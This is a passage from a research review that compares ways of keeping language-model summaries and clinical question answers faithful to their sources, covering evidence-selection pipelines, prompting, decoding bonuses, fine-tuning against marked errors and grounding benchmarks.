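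Chouhan and Gertz's best pipeline only matched the organisers' baseline. They suggest that retrieving a subset of sentences lowered its recall, but their version that read every sentence also had a recall of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the baseline, which used the same model. Their other explanation, that the two prompts differed, fits the results better.

They also tried answering first, then using text similarity to find the supporting sentences. The answers were as relevant as before, but the citations' F1 score was only 0.27, compared with 0.36 when the model read everything and cited as it wrote. Answering first therefore seems to need a capable model for matching too.

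### Letting several models vote

The 2026 systems used much stronger models. In *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) had three OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) select sentences independently, then merged their selections in two ways. On the development cases, keeping every sentence chosen by any model gave a precision of 64.7, a recall of 63.6 and an F1 of 64.2. Keeping only those chosen by a majority raised precision to 72.9 but cut recall to 42.2 and F1 to 53.4.

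Adding a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, raised recall by another nine points but lowered precision by ten. Careful models evidently miss different sentences, so pooling their selections recovers many of the missed ones, though the benefit is limited.

The system's best development score, 65.3, came after extra processing, which the paper describes as conservative and illustrates with filtering out low-confidence sentences. Filtering can't raise recall, but recall rose from 63.6 to 81.0, so something else must have changed as well. The system scored 61.9 on the test cases.

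Irankhah and Fodeh suggest that missing evidence does more harm than extra sentences, but they say they didn't measure the effect on the answers. In their system the harm should be limited, because the step that writes the answer also receives the full note. One variant of this step first drafts an answer with citations, then rewrites it using only the sentences cited. With ten worked examples and the same three models, this variant scored 33.5 for its answers, compared with 28.3 for the ordinary version. But another run with these models scored 34.0, apparently without the rewriting, so the gain may have come from something else.

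### Drafting an answer before choosing the evidence

Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, argue that selecting evidence first is the wrong order, because the smallest sufficient set of evidence depends on what the answer will say. In the aneurysm case, for example, sentence 3 is needed only if the answer mentions the cardiac arrests. The experts marked it as supplementary, and the clinician then cited it after deciding to mention the arrests.

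Their system works in three stages:

1. The model reads the whole note and drafts one or more answers, each citing sentences by number.
2. It reads the note again alongside the drafts and labels every sentence. A sentence is essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it.
3. It writes the final answer from the essential sentences, with the option of using supplementary ones.

Arvan and colleagues expect the second stage to be easier than ordinary selection, since the model only has to recognise what an answer relies on instead of judging relevance in the abstract. Results from the two evidence subtasks give this some support. Their system scored 79.8 when matching a finished answer to its sources and 62.9 when selecting evidence based on the question alone. Irankhah and Fodeh's system scored 80.4 and 61.9. The matching test used more cases, but a gap of 17 or 18 points is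 too large for that to explain.

In the matching test, however, the clinician had written the finished answer. A model's own draft may be incomplete or wrong, and evidence chosen to fit it will have the same fault. Soni and Demner-Fushman's review of answer-first outputs contains examples of both faults. In one, someone asks about treatment for their mother's fluid build-up. The answer lists her medicines but omits the procedure that drained the fluid. Nothing in that draft would have led a second stage to mark the sentence about the procedure as essential.

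In the other, worse example, the model was asked whether a patient should take his medicines in a particular order. It first answered that the note specified none, then cited eight sentences as evidence. The note did contain a schedule for gradually reducing a steroid, but the model didn't cite the sentence containing it.

Writing several drafts should reduce this risk if they differ. A fact that every draft leaves out will still look unnecessary, and drafts from one model are likely to miss the same facts.

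The definition of essential causes a smaller problem when two sentences report the same fact. If either is removed, the other still supports the drafts, so a model that followed the definition literally would classify both as non-essential. The experts followed guidelines under which every sentence that repeats a critical fact is essential.

The published results can't settle the question. Arvan and colleagues report that answering first beat direct classification, but they give no scores for direct classification. They also note that the number of drafts and the amount of reasoning varied between runs, so they couldn't isolate the effect of either.

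The closest available comparison is with Irankhah and Fodeh, who used some of the same models to select evidence directly. Answering first scored one F1 point higher on the test cases. If the test cases resemble the earlier ones, their 47 notes contain about 310 essential sentences, and one point is about three of them. Voting across seven configurations made more difference, raising Arvan and colleagues' score from 59.7 for their best single run to 62.9.

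### Better evidence, but not better answers

Arvan and colleagues came third in selecting evidence but ninth in writing answers. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose selector checks its own choices in a second stage, came fifth in selection and second in writing. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a cascade that rewords the question, selects evidence, writes from that evidence alone, and then matches the answer to its sources. The cascade came first in rewording, seventh in selection, fifth in writing and ninth in matching. Three systems can give only an impression, but a high rank in selection didn't guarantee a high rank in writing.

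One reason may be that answers score higher when they are written like a clinician's. *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained first on medical questions and then on the 20 development cases to learn the expected style. It scored 32.9 on the test cases. Arvan and colleagues scored 31.9 and Irankhah and Fodeh scored 31.0, both using far larger models.

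Style also affected the score of Arvan and colleagues' system. Its answers were as long as the clinicians' but about three school grades harder to read. After the deadline, they tried using separate calls to write an answer freely, rewrite it in a clinical style and then shorten it. The answer score on the development cases rose from 32.2 to 34.1, but the system took 9.5 times as long. Differences of one or two points between designs are therefore weak evidence of how faithful their answers are. Neither Arvan and colleagues nor Shields-Menard and colleagues had people rate the answers.

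### Short notes, few cases and a question to follow

The excerpts averaged 381 words, and the longest had 1,028. The organisers had already removed paragraphs with no relevant sentences, unless they gave useful context, so almost half of what remained was essential or supplementary. A model can read such a short excerpt whole with little risk of losing anything in the middle, so selecting evidence first adds little. Selection would be more useful in a full hospital record but also harder, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

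There are also few cases. Teams tuned their systems on 20, so minor choices change the score considerably. Irankhah and Fodeh's selector scored about four points lower with 3 or 19 worked examples than with 10. Arvan and colleagues' recall was 81.8% for the best development run but 67.0% for the submitted ensemble on the test cases. Soni and Demner-Fushman have since released all 167 cases, but the notes all come from a single medical institution's databases.

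Scores from the two years also can't be compared directly, because both the models and the cases changed. Most of the 2025 results above come from Llama models, while the two best-documented 2026 systems used OpenAI models. The newest model in either system was GPT-5.2, and stronger models have come out since.

The biggest difference between these tasks and general summarisation is that these come with a question. Here, the selector has ten words from a clinician describing exactly what the reader wants to know. Without a question, only a draft can determine which facts need support, which strengthens the case for drafting first. But a bad draft is also more dangerous without one. The person asking about the drained fluid could notice that the answer never mentioned it, while someone reading a general summary would have no question to check it against.

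## Can a strong model be kept to the source without a separate selection step?

A strong model that reads the whole source and writes in one pass can stay fairly close to it, but it still makes claims that the source doesn't support. Stricter instructions, decoding that favours the source's own phrases, and training the model to avoid marked errors seem to help a little. None of the studies behind these methods compared them with a two-stage pipeline, so it is unclear which approach helps more.

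### Telling the model to stay with the source

The easiest way to constrain a model is to add a line to the prompt forbidding outside information. Four of the five prompts that Liu and colleagues used to compare human and model summaries contain such a line. The fifth asks for a summary for lay readers and invites explanations of technical terms. Liu and colleagues also tried three variations on 120 documents. The table shows how often raters preferred the human-written summary to a model's, averaged over the five models. Lower figures are better for the models, and 0.50 is a tie.

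| Prompt | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Full instructions | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Full instructions, listing claims and evidence first | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Full instructions, then correcting the draft | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The full instructions improved the summaries in every respect. They ban outside information, but they also describe the subject area, the quality criteria and the output format, so the ban may explain only part of the improvement.

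In the method that lists claims first, a model picked the three to five most important claims in the source, found evidence for each and wrote the summary from that list. This is close to extracting first in a single call, except that the claims don't have to be quotations. It made the summaries more informative, whereas the separate extraction step that Yuan and Zhang tested made them much less complete. Models may summarise better from a rough list of what matters than from a fixed set of sentences.

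The model received the source and its draft, checked the draft for inaccuracies, unjustified statements and missing claims, and wrote a corrected version. This takes a second call, but the model always has the full source. Liu and colleagues suggest that the revision tends to drop content the model is unsure about.

These differences are small for a sample of 120 documents. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3, which should hardly matter, changed the coherence figure by three points, as much as listing claims changed the faithfulness figure. With every prompt, the human summary still won on faithfulness in roughly two thirds or more of comparisons.

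In Mohammadi's pilot, a similar instruction almost entirely stopped two small models from filling gaps, perhaps because the questions made the gaps obvious. A prompt can also require a citation for every sentence, though models often leave some out.

### Changing how the model chooses words

A model can ignore an instruction, so some methods intervene in the choice of each token instead. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, describe a method from March 2026 that favours pairs of adjacent tokens found in the source. Before the model starts writing, a program collects every such pair within a sentence into a set B. The model gives each possible next token v a score L(v), which the program adjusts:

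L′(v) = L(v) + α if B contains the pair (previous token, v)

L′(v) = L(v) otherwise

The bonus α is 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 for Mistral Nemo and 6 for Gemma 2 9B. Because probability grows exponentially with a token's score, a bonus of 3 multiplies a token's probability relative to tokens without the bonus by about 20, and a bonus of 6 by about 400. The program makes no adjustment when the end-of-summary token already has the highest score, because the bonus could make the model keep writing. With Llama, the method changed the top-scoring token at 7 to 10% of steps.

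In a summary of the invented blood pressure trial, the bonus should make "randomised" less likely, because that word isn't in the report. But it wouldn't prevent the model from swapping the two results, because the correct figure, 14, and the incorrect one, 5, get the same bonus after "by".

Human raters compared 50 pairs of Llama summaries written with and without BLooP. They found the BLooP version more faithful in nine pairs and less faithful in four, with no difference in the other 37. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but 13 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as nine to four about 27% of the time. The raters were almost evenly divided on informativeness and saw no difference in readability in any pair.

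The automatic scores don't show whether the summaries stay closer to the source, because they compare them with human-written references instead. ROUGE-2 on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose by one to three points, depending on the model. BLooP also made Llama copy more. Of the reference words that weren't in the article, Llama's summaries contained 4.0% without BLooP and 2.0% with it. Iyer and Caragea consider this a good trade-off, but they didn't compare summaries that copied equally heavily, so BLooP may do no more than an instruction to quote more often.

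BLooP needs only a quick table lookup for each token and no extra model call, but a developer must be able to change the model's token scores as it generates text. This is easy with open models but generally not possible with the strongest commercial ones.

### Training against marked errors

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained models to avoid the particular words that made earlier summaries unfaithful. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised short chat conversations and news articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC. GPT-4o then marked any span that was inconsistent with the source. This produced 111,897 training examples, 43% of which had at least one marked span.

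Most of an unfaithful summary is usually sound. In Llama 3.1 8B's unfaithful summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example, GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens as unfaithful on average. Training a model against whole unfaithful summaries would also discourage a lot of correct text.

Huang and colleagues tried three ways of using the marks, each combined with ordinary training on the faithful summaries. Two of them add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If p is the probability that the model gives to a marked token and ε is the weight on bad examples, the terms are

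gradient ascent: ε log p

unlikelihood training: −ε log(1 − p)

The gradient ascent term, ε log p, and the unlikelihood term both fall as the token's probability p falls, so both teach the model to avoid the token. But ε log p has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing p down even when the token is already very improbable. The unlikelihood term approaches zero, so its effect fades once the model has learned to avoid the token. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only at a weight of 0.01 and could leave the model unable to write coherent text at higher weights. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 0.7.

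The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then moves the original model's weights towards the first copy and away from the second:

new weights = original + (1 − ε) × change from faithful training − ε × change from unfaithful training

The table shows a GPT-4o judge's consistency scores, out of 5, for summaries of chat conversations. The baseline is the same model trained only on the faithful summaries.

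| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Unlikelihood training worked best for the two smaller models, and task vector negation worked best for the two larger ones. But choosing a bigger model made more difference, since the gap between the smallest and largest Llama models' baselines was more than twice the biggest gain from any of the three methods. Model choice also mattered more than pipeline design in the experiment with book highlights.

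GPT-4o both marked the errors and judged the results, so a model could raise its score by learning to avoid what GPT-4o marks as errors, even where GPT-4o is wrong. AlignScore, which wasn't used to mark errors, rose too, by 0.015 to 0.028 with unlikelihood training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how reliable GPT-4o's marks are.

This training had mixed results in one of their examples. Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday, so she needs someone else to pick up the balloons. Robert agrees and asks her to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary wrongly has Robert providing the address. Unlikelihood training corrected this. Task vector negation produced a summary in which Pam provides the address, but it wrongly has her asking for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

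### How faithful are current models?

Liu and colleagues collected summaries from five leading models between March and May 2026. They split each summary into claims and checked the claims with four automatic methods. The table shows the average scores when the methods could use only the source as evidence. These scores correspond roughly to the percentage of supported claims.

| Source material | Human summaries | Average of five models | Best model |
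|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 84.3 | 78.0 | GPT-5.4, 78.9 |
| Scientific papers, for lay readers | 68.9 | 74.1 | GPT-5.4, 75.2 |
| Sets of news articles | 81.6 | 75.1 | GPT-5.4, 76.3 |
| Recorded research talks | 79.8 | 73.4 | GPT-5.4, 74.8 |
| EU laws in 24 languages | 85.0 | 78.7 | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.3 |

By these scores, 21 to 27% of the models' claims had no support in the source. This probably overstates the true rate, since the same methods also rejected 15 to 20% of the claims in human summaries on four of the five datasets. Human writers will have added some of those claims deliberately as context, but the checkers probably rejected others by mistake. The gap of about six points between models and humans on those four datasets is more informative than the absolute scores. GPT-5.4 ran all the checks, so its narrow lead over the other models could reflect a bias towards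 its own writing.

Human raters also preferred the human summaries, ranking them above a given model's 66 to 90% of the time across 1,820 documents. The models' training data may have included some of these published summaries, so Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new ones. The models scored 0.32 to 0.45 points out of 5 below the new summaries for faithfulness, a slightly larger gap than the 0.29 to 0.38 points with the published ones.

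The errors can be small and hard to spot. When the five models wrote abstracts for the study itself, Claude reported eight linguistic measures instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. Gemini called one of the checking methods FactCheck instead of FaStFact. GPT wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, although the study found that GPT had. The correct information was in the text the models had read. Even if a separate step had selected the right sentences, the model writing the abstract could still have made the same mistakes.

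Public leaderboards also show that leading models make errors when they work from a document. Each of the 1,719 examples in the FACTS Grounding benchmark contains an instruction, a document and a user's request, which isn't always for a summary. In the first version, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, three LLM judges rejected responses that didn't properly address the request and checked the rest against the document. The scores below come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), except GPT-5.2's, which Doroshenko reported in a newsletter.

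| Model | Date of score | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 69.0% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 54.7% |
| o3 | 2025 | 36.2% |

A response can be faithful to the source and still fail because it didn't do what the user asked. Newer models don't always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on it, even though it scored almost seven points higher across the whole suite, which also tests knowledge, search and image understanding.

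Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries. It keeps the test articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, and has added a more difficult set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have come out since all these tests, so current error rates may be lower.

### Does more reasoning help?

Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably make its summaries more faithful. Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on how-to articles, scientific papers and scientific tables. As effort rose, two measures of faithfulness fell, AlignScore markedly and SummaC more gently. ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure similarity to reference summaries, hardly changed.

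They suggest that GPT-5 "over-thinks" the source and fills gaps that aren't there. It might also combine and reword more when it reasons longer, which can lower both scores without adding errors. Human raters assessed GPT-5 only at its standard medium setting and found it more faithful than GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, Yuan and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same prompt with reasoning budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The table shows the scores out of 100.

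| Reasoning tokens | News: AlignScore | News: SummaC | Papers: AlignScore | Papers: SummaC | Tables: AlignScore | Tables: SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 32.2 | 87.8 | 48.3 | 98.9 | 30.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 32.8 | 97.6 | 47.6 | 99.4 | 29.4 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 31.8 | 74.7 | 53.2 | 98.7 | 29.6 |

Faithfulness scores showed no steady trend as the reasoning budget grew. For scientific papers, the largest budget gave the best SummaC score and the worst AlignScore, so the two measures disagree. The 23-point swing in AlignScore is also hard to believe, especially as some of the study's other AlignScore results look wrong. The experiment gives no reason to use a larger reasoning budget, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

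Reasoning models had the highest average faithfulness scores in Yuan and Zhang's main experiment. But the models' summaries were also relatively extractive, so copying may explain some of that lead. Reasoning doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 scored 36.2% and 69.6% on FACTS Grounding.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Listing claims with their evidence directs the model's attention to the source, which a larger token budget doesn't do by itself.

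### Do long context windows make selection obsolete?

The models in Yuan and Zhang's main experiment accept between 200,000 and a million tokens, while the scientific papers, the longest type of document tested, averaged about 6,500 tokens. But a model that can take in a whole document may still rely on some parts more than others.

Liu and colleagues split their scientific papers into three equal groups by length and compared the scores that LLM judges gave to human and model summaries. Positive figures mean the human summaries scored higher.

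| Papers | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.26 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | +0.35 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.57 | +0.54 | +0.13 |

The models' deficit in faithfulness more than doubled from the shortest papers to the longest, and their deficit in informativeness tripled. This evidence comes from summarisation itself and from leading models of 2026. However, longer papers may also be more complicated, and the study didn't lengthen a paper while keeping its relevant content the same.

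The BLooP experiments come closer to that test. Iyer and Caragea had three models summarise 618 computer science papers from the abstract alone, from the abstract with the introduction and conclusion, and from the full text. These are the ROUGE-1 scores without BLooP:

| Model | Abstract | Abstract, introduction and conclusion | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
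| Gemma 2 9B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 36.9 |

The extra text did no harm and may have helped slightly, even though these are small models. But the reference summaries are very short, and an abstract states a paper's main point near the start, where a model is unlikely to miss it. ROUGE also doesn't measure whether the longer input led to more unsupported claims. Length is probably a bigger problem when a summary needs details from throughout the document.

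BLooP worked less well with longer inputs, raising ROUGE-1 by 0.7 to 1.1 points with abstracts but lowering it by about 0.4 with full papers. A long paper contains so many word pairs that favouring them gives the model less guidance. Iyer and Caragea suggest removing the less important pairs when the source is long. A developer could combine extraction with BLooP by taking the pairs only from an extract, but Iyer and Caragea didn't test this.

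The experiment on extracting statistical evidence from full articles, which was not a summarisation task, gives the clearest evidence that surrounding text does harm. The question-answering experiments described earlier found much smaller effects, but those models had a question to guide them. In summarisation, document order mattered by far the most with the longest inputs.

Even if long inputs remain a problem, a selector may not solve it, because a language model that selects sentences has to read the same long document. Extraction should help with length only if selecting sentences is easier for the model than summarising, or if the selector doesn't read the whole document at once.
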